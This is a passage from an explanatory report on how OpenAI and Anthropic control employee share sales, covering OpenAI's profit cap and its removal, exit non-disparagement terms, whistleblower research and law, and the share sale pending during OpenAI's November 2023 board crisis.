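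Some of the figures don't come from completed trades. Reports in April that put Anthropic at about $1 trillion were based partly on two bids, at $960 billion and $1.05 trillion, and one shareholder's offer to sell at $1.15 trillion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*. In May the PreStocks token implied a valuation of more than $1.5 trillion, according to Beluga. Prices can also differ because buyers get different things. A share with full rights is worth more than an interest in an SPV that the company may not recognise, and an SPV's price may include fees.

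Still, these prices contain some information. In April, they were far above the $380 billion valuation from Anthropic's latest funding round, and the valuation in the next round, about a month later, was close to them. By contrast, The Next Web (2026) reported Caplight data showing five sellers of OpenAI shares for every buyer in the first quarter of 2026, and Anderson said that bids were often below the company's last official valuation. Unofficial prices were a reasonable sign of which company investors wanted more, but a poor guide to what an employee could get for all of their shares.

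### The power to choose shareholders

Together, these rules let a private company choose its shareholders and decide when its employees can sell. In an official sale, such as the one OpenAI arranged with Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer in 2025, the company has already approved the buyers before staff see the offer. An employee who needs money for a house or a tax bill in March has few options if the next sale is in October.

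A company has good reasons to have some of this control. It needs to know who its owners are, because they may have votes and legal rights. In Delaware, stockholders can ask to inspect some of a company's records if they have a proper purpose, so a competitor or a foreign government might buy a small stake and try to get information this way. Companies can limit these rights by contract, but keeping such buyers out is simpler. Consent rules also help a company comply with securities law and stay below the limit on shareholder numbers. The Linqto and Meyer cases suggest that outside buyers need some protection from intermediaries, although a consent rule doesn't stop fraud by people who never had any shares to sell.

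Anthropic's ban on SPVs makes more sense as a way of knowing who ultimately owns its shares than as a way of limiting the number of shareholders. An SPV's owners can change without the company noticing, but the SPV normally still counts as one holder, which is one reason companies have tolerated SPVs.

Control over transfers could also protect a company's public mission. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so while the company was private, its board had a reason to keep shares away from investors who might want to do that. But directors could use the same control to favour investors who won't challenge them, so whether it protects the public depends on who the directors are and how they use it.

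One argument against these restrictions is that employees accepted shares as part of their pay but depend on management to turn them into cash. Management could use that dependence against employees who criticize it. Employees also have no say in the price, which the company often settles with investors while raising money for itself.

This can cost employees a lot. Someone who sold $1 million of shares in Anthropic's staff sale in early 2026 gave up stock that investors valued at about $2.4 million by the end of May. The sale was voluntary, though, and employees received the same price outside investors had just paid. Company-run sales can also work in employees' favour. When sellers of OpenAI shares outnumbered buyers early in 2026, a company-run sale at the official valuation would have paid more than many outside bids.

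An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets argues that Anthropic restricted staff sales because they could have lowered the price of its next funding round. That is plausible, since investors who can buy from employees have less need to buy from the company, but it is an interpretation of Anthropic's motives. Unofficial prices were also above the price of the May round, so a few more staff sales might not have lowered the price of the next round, though a large wave of sales could have.

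A company could get most of the benefits of transfer restrictions with much less control over sales. It could bar competitors and other specific buyers, require everyone else to identify themselves, and announce sale dates in advance. Employees would then know when they could sell, and the board would need a stated reason to refuse a buyer. Now that Anthropic is listed, its staff no longer need board approval to sell on the market, but OpenAI's staff still need OpenAI's written consent.

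## How OpenAI's profit cap limited what employees could sell

Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff sold profit participation units (PPUs), which, unlike ordinary shares, had capped returns. Returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. A buyer who expected OpenAI to become enormously profitable therefore had to consider how much of that profit a unit could pay out.

### The 2019 structure

OpenAI introduced the cap in March 2019, when it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI (2019) expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. It negotiated a cap in advance with each limited partner, and the limited partners included employees as well as investors.

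TechCrunch pointed out that the first cap was so high that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after $1 billion in returns. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the last $500 million. OpenAI still expected the cap to matter if the company succeeded, because it thought it would then create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

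OpenAI also tried to prevent directors from using their votes to enrich themselves. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake at any time, and directors with a stake could not vote on payouts to investors and employees.

Less is known about the later caps. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's July 2019 investment. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the multiple for new investors.

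Microsoft's figure came out in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its charitable mission. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times its investment, which fits Altman's remark.

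### What staff held

The best public source on employees' PPUs is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract governing the company through which employees held them. According to its first page, the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to make one. OpenAI could put all its cash into research and pay holders nothing, so a PPU was a share of whatever OpenAI chose to pay out. An employee who wanted money within a few years probably had to sell the PPU.

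The same contract let OpenAI set all the terms of those sales, and only fully vested units could qualify. A new holder whom OpenAI did not admit as a member was entitled to payments on the unit but could not vote or inspect the company's books.

The published pages of the contract do not include the cap on staff units. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) notes that OpenAI never disclosed it, but later gives an unsourced figure of 10 times. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the cap for the earliest employees at 100 times. Calculating the cap in dollars from either figure requires knowing what amount OpenAI multiplied. For investors, it was the money they invested, but employees received their units as pay. OpenAI may have used the units' value on the grant date, though it has not published the method.

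### The order of payment

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, gave the fullest account of who would get paid first. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that under the 2023 terms each investor had a "target redemption amount", the total it was due to receive. OpenAI had to pay these targets, which added up to $275 billion, before the nonprofit could collect whatever was left (the residual).

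The nonprofit had its own target of $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million value placed on the intellectual property it had contributed. That gave it about 2.2% of the first $275 billion, while Microsoft's $92 billion was about a third.

It is less clear where employees stood in the order of payment. According to Sacra's summary, the earliest investors and employees would be paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit would receive whatever was left. Sacra is a weak source for this, and OpenAI has not published the full order. But Sacra and Schizer agree that the nonprofit came last, so it would have received very little if OpenAI had been only moderately profitable.

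### How a cap changes the price

The payoff from a capped unit is the smaller of two numbers:

**payoff = min(uncapped share of profit, cap)**

Suppose a unit has a 90% chance of being worth $0.50 and a 10% chance of being worth $300. Without a cap, its expected value, the average over many such bets, is:

0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $300 = $30.45

With a cap of $100, the good outcome pays $100 instead of $300:

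0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $100 = $10.45

A buyer who needs to break even on average would pay up to $30.45 for the uncapped unit but only $10.45 for the capped one. The $20 difference is the average value of the nonprofit's 10% chance of receiving $200.

The cap also changes what the holder gains if OpenAI does better than expected. If the good outcome improves from $300 to $600, the uncapped unit's expected value rises by $30, while the capped unit's stays the same. The holder still wants OpenAI to succeed, because raising the chance of the good outcome from 10% to 11% adds about $1 to the capped unit's expected value, compared with $3 for the uncapped one.

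The cap reduces a unit's value only if it is low enough. With a cap of $1,000 instead of $100, the unit in the example would be worth the full $30.45. The cap did not prevent large sales, since investors bought staff units at valuations of $27 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in October 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much it lowered the price, because only the price per unit is public.

### What happened to the cap on resale

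Suppose an employee sells the unit from the example to a fund for $10.45. If the $100 cap stays with the unit, the fund can get back at most about 9.6 times what it paid. A higher sale price reduces the buyer's maximum gain, and nobody would knowingly pay more than $100 for the unit.

If the cap were instead reset for each buyer at 100 times the purchase price, the fund could pay $30 and collect up to $3,000. The cap would no longer affect the $300 outcome, so the nonprofit would lose its expected $20. Employees could then have sold the nonprofit's share of the profits along with their own.

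Under the 2023 contract, the cap probably stayed with a unit by default when it changed hands. When a member transferred an interest, "all economic attributes" passed to the new holder unless the contract provided otherwise or OpenAI agreed to a change. The contract's examples of these attributes include the units themselves and any duty to return payments, but not the cap. Still, a limit on what a unit pays seems clearly economic. OpenAI could have agreed on different terms with a buyer, and its terms with Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the others are not public.

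### From higher caps to no caps

OpenAI loosened the caps before it removed them. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this when the forum post on the profit cap appeared. Firmer evidence emerged at the trial in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which, according to GeekWire, had a footnote showing a 20% annual increase starting in 2025.

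At that rate a cap doubles in about four years and grows sixfold in ten. The $100 cap in the example would reach about $299 after six years. If the odds and payoffs stayed the same, the capped unit would then be worth $30.31, almost as much as the uncapped one. It is not clear whether these increases also applied to staff units.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati) reported that the company planned to exchange its shareholders' profit-sharing units for conventional stock. The exchange took effect with the recapitalisation on 28 October. Employees who had held capped units now held conventional stock, with no cap on its value, and from January 2026 OpenAI paid staff in restricted stock units.

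OpenAI gives no ratio for converting staff units into shares in its description of the new structure. A fair ratio would presumably have given employees with low caps fewer shares than those with high caps. Without the ratio, outsiders can't tell whether that happened or how much each group gained.

The nonprofit gave up the residual and received two things:

- **Stock.** It got 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. By May 2026 the value was approaching $200 billion.
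- **A warrant.** This is a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cites a report in The Information that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reaches a valuation of $5 trillion.

### Whether it was a good exchange for the nonprofit

The nonprofit exchanged a claim on very large profits for a share of profits of any size. The table roughly compares the two, using the targets from the trial. It assumes that OpenAI fills everyone's target at the same rate and that the 20% increases apply to every target. It leaves out the warrant, investors who joined after 2023, and the dilution of the 26% stake when OpenAI issues new shares.

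| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part under the 2023 targets | Nonprofit's part after ten 20% increases | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $22 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under the original targets, the nonprofit does better with stock if total payouts stay below about $363 billion. Ten annual increases in the targets raise that threshold to about $2.25 trillion. The increases had already taken away much of what the nonprofit stood to receive, particularly if profits arrived late. Schizer also testified at the trial that the increases for investors came at the expense of the nonprofit's residual.

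Critics care most about the profits above the caps, which would go to the nonprofit. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the caps already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz dismissed one projection that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion as "deeply silly". But he thought most of OpenAI's expected profit, averaged over possible outcomes, lay beyond the first $1 trillion. He also argued that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI should alone have been worth 20% to 40% of the company, before counting any profits above the caps.

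Some critics argued that profits meant for charity could end up with OpenAI's investors, co-founders and employees, Fortune (2025) reported. Brockman testified that his stake alone was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Obsolete argued that investors' fight to remove the cap suggests they saw a real chance of reaching it, since a cap costs them nothing unless OpenAI does extremely well. Microsoft's numbers support this. Its new stake was worth about $135 billion, compared with a target of $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one 20% increase. But the stake could still fall in value, and its price in October 2025 already reflected the expected end of the caps.

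### OpenAI's case for ordinary stock

Altman said in May 2025 that the capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with "many great AGI companies". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Taylor gave OpenAI's more practical reason in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, writing that the change would let it raise the capital its mission required. OpenAI had also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance.

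OpenAI also needed to attract staff. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) argued that the new structure would help it compete for "capital and top talent". This is plausible because Anthropic paid its staff in ordinary options and stock units, so a researcher with offers from both companies had to weigh uncapped equity against capped units.

OpenAI's lawyers later went further, telling The American Lawyer (2026) that the company's mission would not have been feasible without for-profit partnerships and structures. But that is mainly a reason to have investors, and OpenAI had attracted them with capped returns since 2019.

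Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, denied that capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment held back fundraising. He was probably right about that cap, but by 2021 new investors were apparently getting single-digit caps. An investor who expects to lose everything nine times out of ten may find a cap of seven times unattractive. OpenAI could have offered new investors higher caps instead of abolishing caps for everyone, including staff and investors who had already accepted the old terms. It has not publicly shown why that would have failed.

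### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed its recapitalization. Delaware's Kathy Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Neither attorney general objected, but each set conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings required that the nonprofit keep its powers to appoint the company's directors and halt a model's release. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must also have access to the company's research, models and employees.

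Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained similar terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which also requires annual public reports on OpenAI's progress towards its mission. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or a change of control. Bonta's decision not to object relied on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum does not estimate the value of the profits above the caps, so it does not settle the critics' main complaint.

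These terms restrict how directors may act on safety but don't bring back a limit on returns, so employees and investors now gain from every additional dollar of value. Obsolete judged the result a win on governance compared with OpenAI's earlier proposal, but an enormous loss on the caps.

Musk's lawsuit did not settle the dispute either. National Law Review explains that in May 2026 the jury found he had sued too late, without deciding whether his claims were right.

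### Who pushed for the change

The clearest pressure to restructure came from investors in primary rounds. SoftBank had agreed to put $22.5 billion of new money into OpenAI if it completed the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Obsolete counted $26.6 billion that OpenAI might have had to repay investors if it had kept the old structure. Such conditions show that investors wanted the change and had the leverage to ask for it, but they don't prove that OpenAI couldn't have raised money from anyone else.

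OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval and at one point wanted Microsoft to give up its rights to future profits in exchange for about 33% of the new company, according to Muppidi and Holmes in *OpenAI Seeks New Financial Concessions From Microsoft, a Top Shareholder*. Microsoft ended up with 27%.

There is no public evidence that anyone buying employee shares made the purchase conditional on the end of the caps. SoftBank's purchases from staff in 2024 and 2025 went ahead while the caps were in place, as did the $6.6 billion sale that closed in early October 2025, a few weeks before the recapitalisation. But it is hard to separate buyers of employee shares from direct investors, because they were often the same firms. SoftBank and Thrive Capital both bought from staff, as Clark reported, and both also invested in OpenAI directly. A firm that had already made its demands in a funding round did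 not need to repeat them in a staff sale.

Buyers in the October 2025 sale also knew that OpenAI planned to remove the caps. In the earlier example, the unit was worth $10.45 with a permanent cap and $30.45 without one, so a buyer who saw an 80% chance of removal would value it at $26.45. Employees who sold that month may therefore have received part of the value of removing the caps before OpenAI removed them.

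## How control over access to sales affects what staff will say

While a company is private, its equity is worth much less to an employee who can't take part in its share sales. Suppose someone leaves with $3 million of vested equity and the company excludes them from future sales. They still own the equity, but they may have to wait years for a listing that might never come. If the equity is now worth only 40% of its official price to them, exclusion has cost them $1.8 million.

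A company's power to exclude people from sales can affect what staff say even if it never uses that power. If the same person thinks that publishing a critical article carries a one-in-ten chance of exclusion, the article has an expected cost of $180,000. A company can truthfully say that it has never punished a critic while its staff keep quiet because it could. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the articles that people decided not to write.

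### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against the company and promised not to disparage it. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story on 17 May 2024, reported that the agreement banned them for life from criticizing the company and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

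Companies that want departing staff to promise not to criticize them usually offer extra severance pay in return. OpenAI instead required the promise from anyone who wanted to keep equity they had already earned, which one employment lawyer called "egregious and unusual". A separation letter gave leavers 60 days to sign, but in two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

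One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, warning in new papers that people who didn't sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged. For someone with no other way to sell, that is close to losing the equity, yet OpenAI could still say it had never taken back anyone's vested units.

OpenAI based these threats on the contract of Aestas, the company that held its employees' units. The documents, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in sales and let it reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed.

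The contract also allowed OpenAI to buy out a former employee at any time for "Fair Market Value". Former employees said that each time they received units, they had to tell the US tax authority that the grant's fair market value was $0. They worried that OpenAI could use the same figure to take their units for nothing, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). OpenAI said it had never cancelled vested equity or required anyone to sell at $0.

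### Who refused and who signed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 without signing. When LessWrong user simeon_c suggested that donors compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and clarified that this total included the equity. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million, which at 85% would mean the family had roughly $350,000 of other wealth.

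Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. He still wasn't completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

Vox reported that most of the others gave in under the pressure. Whistleblower Network News cited anonymous sources who said that few employees would talk publicly about OpenAI, partly because of the exit agreements. This is the most direct evidence that the threat affected what people said, but it comes from a small number of unnamed people. Staff might also have kept quiet out of loyalty, or because they wanted another job in the industry.

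Some people who signed don't seem to have felt threatened. One of them, who had since sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest, commented on the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could block a sale. A clause can't deter people who don't know about it, but nearly everyone at OpenAI must have known about this one by the end of May 2024.

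### OpenAI's response

Altman apologised the day after the first story, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The leaked documents make this account harder to accept. Altman's signature was on the Aestas papers, and Kwon's was on a separation letter that contained the threat. People do sign long contracts without reading every clause, but the letter stated the condition in plain language, and OpenAI's staff had enforced it in emails that spring.

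Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, unless the promise had been mutual. The release covered a majority of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo would keep his equity under the new policy.

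Even people OpenAI had released from non-disparagement agreements could be slow to speak. One former employee wrote on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they were still obliged not to mention that the agreement had existed. They emailed the company and got permission before saying anything in public.

In its May memo, OpenAI promised former staff that they could keep their units, but not that they could sell them. One former employee asked OpenAI in late May whether there were any circumstances in which it would exclude people from tender offers, and had received no answer when CNBC published its story on 11 June.

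### The rules for former staff

By then CNBC had obtained an internal document on OpenAI's share sales, which divided sellers into current employees, former employees, and former employees who worked for competitors. About two weeks later, CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that OpenAI had abandoned most of these distinctions.

| | Earlier practice | Promise of June 2024 |
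|---|---|---|
| Limit on each person's sales | In at least two offers, $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff | The same for everyone |
| Former staff at competitors | No place in the official offer, only separate deals with OpenAI or buyers it had approved | Same treatment as other former staff |
| Forced buyout at fair market value | Allowed at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise its documents |
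| Too many shares on offer | Not reported | Current staff sell first |

OpenAI had defended the earlier rules by pointing out that former employees got the same price as everyone else. But former employees could sell less in each round. OpenAI aimed to hold about one sale a year, so a former employee with $10 million of units would need about five years to sell what a current employee could sell in one round. Former employees also typically sold months after current ones.

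OpenAI had a better argument for treating shareholders who worked for competitors separately. It said the law required it to give every buyer and seller in a tender offer the same information, which in the past had included details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. A company might reasonably not want to send those details to someone at Anthropic. But treating them separately also penalised people for choosing certain employers. One lawyer told CNBC that this amounted to "undue pressure", while Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray said private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over their equity.

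The June promise did not cover donation rounds, in which staff could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. OpenAI had earlier suggested it would probably offer these only to current employees.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The sales since June 2024 suggest that OpenAI mostly followed the policy it adopted that month. In the SoftBank sale later that year, everyone had the same limit, and people at competitors appeared to be eligible. Goldman reported a $2 million guarantee for former employees, which was no higher than their old limit. But the June policy had openly kept the priority for current staff, and that priority may not have mattered in a sale that fell short of its maximum.

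Former employees could also sell in October 2025, according to Clark, and in the August 2026 buyback, according to Calcalist. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reported that OpenAI opened a donation round to them as well in November 2025, about 18 months after first telling staff to expect one. There is no public report of OpenAI excluding a former employee from any of these sales for criticising it.

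This is good evidence of how OpenAI has behaved, but former employees also need to know what it could do. OpenAI made its promise in a policy document, and companies can usually change their own policies. It promised the same limit to "all sellers", which doesn't guarantee that everyone may sell. Vox called for a specific commitment not to exclude anyone for criticising the company or refusing to sign a document, but OpenAI has not published one.

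General eligibility rules can also leave people unable to sell. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares. He said he couldn't sell them until after an IPO and a lock-up, a period after a listing when existing holders may not sell. If the next sales require two years' service, as the October 2025 sale did, he won't qualify. That rule applies equally to critics and supporters, so it gives OpenAI much less leverage than the power to choose which individuals can sell.

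### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements, but Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It began removing them that June, after deciding that their routine use conflicted with its mission.

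McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic was free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this. Another forum user objected that the agreements they knew of clearly banned any mention of the non-disparagement terms. McCandlish replied that Anthropic didn't deny having offered confidential agreements and would now let people talk about them, but would still honour its own obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

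Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, was among those who signed an agreement restricting criticism of the company. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he describes accepting a cash payment and later feeling that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. He had no equity for Anthropic to threaten, and the company released him when he asked. Paying for silence also restricts criticism, but someone who turns down the money is no worse off than before, whereas a person who refused OpenAI's terms stood to lose years of pay.

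### Stock options and whistleblowing

The closest statistical evidence comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies accused of misreporting their finances gave ordinary employees more stock options, and whether employees with more options were less likely to report wrongdoing.

The researchers identified the companies from shareholder class actions filed from 1996 to 2011. Their sample had 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to Columbia Business School (2016). They compared these companies with the other companies in a large executive pay database that had faced no such allegation.

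Posner (2016) gives the main results. The figures are options granted to ordinary employees, as a percentage of all the company's shares:

| Companies | Options granted |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37% |
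| Accused companies without a whistleblower, during the violation | 2.44% |

Accused companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those with one. The gap was similar for all the options employees held, which covered 6.14% of shares at companies without a whistleblower and 3.47% at those with one.

These differences are large, but they don't prove that options kept anyone quiet. Companies that grant many options may differ from others in age, size, industry or other ways that affect whistleblowing. The researchers call their evidence "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why employees spoke or stayed silent. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects.

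The sums involved may have been surprisingly small. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, options over 2.44% of the shares would cover about $4,900 of stock per employee, compared with $2,700 at 1.37%. An extra $2,200 of stock, most of which the employee would still have to pay for, seems unlikely to persuade many people to ignore a fraud. Staff at AI companies can have millions of dollars at stake, so if the effect is real, it could be much stronger there.

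In other ways the study fits AI companies poorly. Accounting fraud inflates the share price, so reporting it lowers the value of employees' shares. A warning about a dangerous model may not affect the price. The companies in the study were also publicly listed, so their employees could sell vested shares without permission. The results therefore show the effect of owning equity but not of an employer's control over who can sell it.

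*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, describes an experiment in which 211 people were given a scenario where their options would vest either soon or much later, and were either valuable or worthless at the current price. When vesting was near, people with valuable options were more willing to report fraud than people with worthless ones. They may have wanted to stop the fraud before it destroyed the company, or they may have planned to sell before reporting it. Half the participants who held options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud and had the chance.

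The same draft cites an earlier study in which people with unrestricted stock were less likely to report wrongdoing than people with restricted stock. An employee who needs the company's permission for every sale is in a weaker position than one whose restriction ends on a fixed date, because the company can threaten to refuse permission. The study therefore may not show that unsellable shares make staff at private companies more outspoken.

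### Equity as a shared reward for silence

Employees who own shares may stay quiet even if their company never threatens anyone, because bad news can lower the value of their shares. Shivaram Rajgopal, a co-author of the study, said, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a related argument in an open letter described by Time. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and called for a right to warn the public without fear of reprisal.

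Owning shares can also discourage staff from criticizing the company, apart from any threat of exclusion from sales. Suppose 1,000 employees each hold $5 million of shares, and one of them publishes something that lowers the price by 2%. The critic loses $100,000, and the other 999 together lose about $100 million. Exclusion from sales could cost the critic far more than the fall in the price, but the fall gives every colleague a reason to be annoyed, even if the company promises equal access to sales.

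A good counterargument is that employees who own shares also have a reason to prevent disasters. A serious accident could destroy much of the company's value, so an employee who sees one coming might give a warning to protect their own wealth. This argument is strongest for internal warnings about risks that would hurt the company soon. It is weaker if the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, or if avoiding it would mean falling behind a competitor.

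*'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho called the leading AI companies overvalued even though his OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. Ho was criticizing the price, not safety, but his comments could still have reduced the value of his own shares.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, four months after joining and two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up the money probably made his warning more credible, but people shouldn't have to do that to be believed. Other researchers have resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock. Public resignations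 like these can't show how many others kept quiet to protect their shares.

### What the law protects

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. Such awards can be worth 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke the rule.

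But this protection covers only reports of possible securities law violations. An employee who believes that OpenAI misled investors about its safety testing could use it. An employee who only thinks a model is too dangerous to release probably could not, because releasing it may be legal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

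SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent such reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to California's attorney general. Shutting a current employee out of a share sale because of a report could plausibly count as retaliation. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

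But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside those roles who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. It is less clear how far the law helps former employees, who most need the company's permission to sell.

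The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports of AI security vulnerabilities and AI-related violations of federal law, whether or not the person's job involved safety. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights. But the bill also mainly covers reports to the government and within companies, so it would not give a former employee a general right to criticise OpenAI in public and still sell shares in its next tender offer.

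## How a pending share sale bore on OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, employees were weeks away from selling units at about three times the price of the previous sale. Within three days, nearly all of them had threatened to leave. The pending sale gave them a strong financial reason to want Altman back, and this is a popular explanation for their threat. They also had other reasons, and the public evidence only partly separates the influence of the sale from the influence of those reasons.

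### The sale and the five days

The previous sale, around April 2023, had valued OpenAI at $27 billion. The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead OpenAI Tender Offer* reported that the next sale would value the company at $80 billion or more, over 60 times its annualised revenue. The valuation was eventually set at $86 billion. The Information also reported that the buyers, led by Thrive Capital, planned to spend up to $1 billion, possibly more, on units held by employees and other investors.

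Four directors voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They signed the decision on 16 November.

- **Friday 17 November.** The board told Altman at noon, Pacific time. It also removed Greg Brockman as a director, and he resigned as president that day. Three senior researchers followed him.
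- **Saturday 18 November.** Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. By that night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, prepared a new subsidiary that could hire him.
- **Sunday 19 November.** The board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and members of his team.
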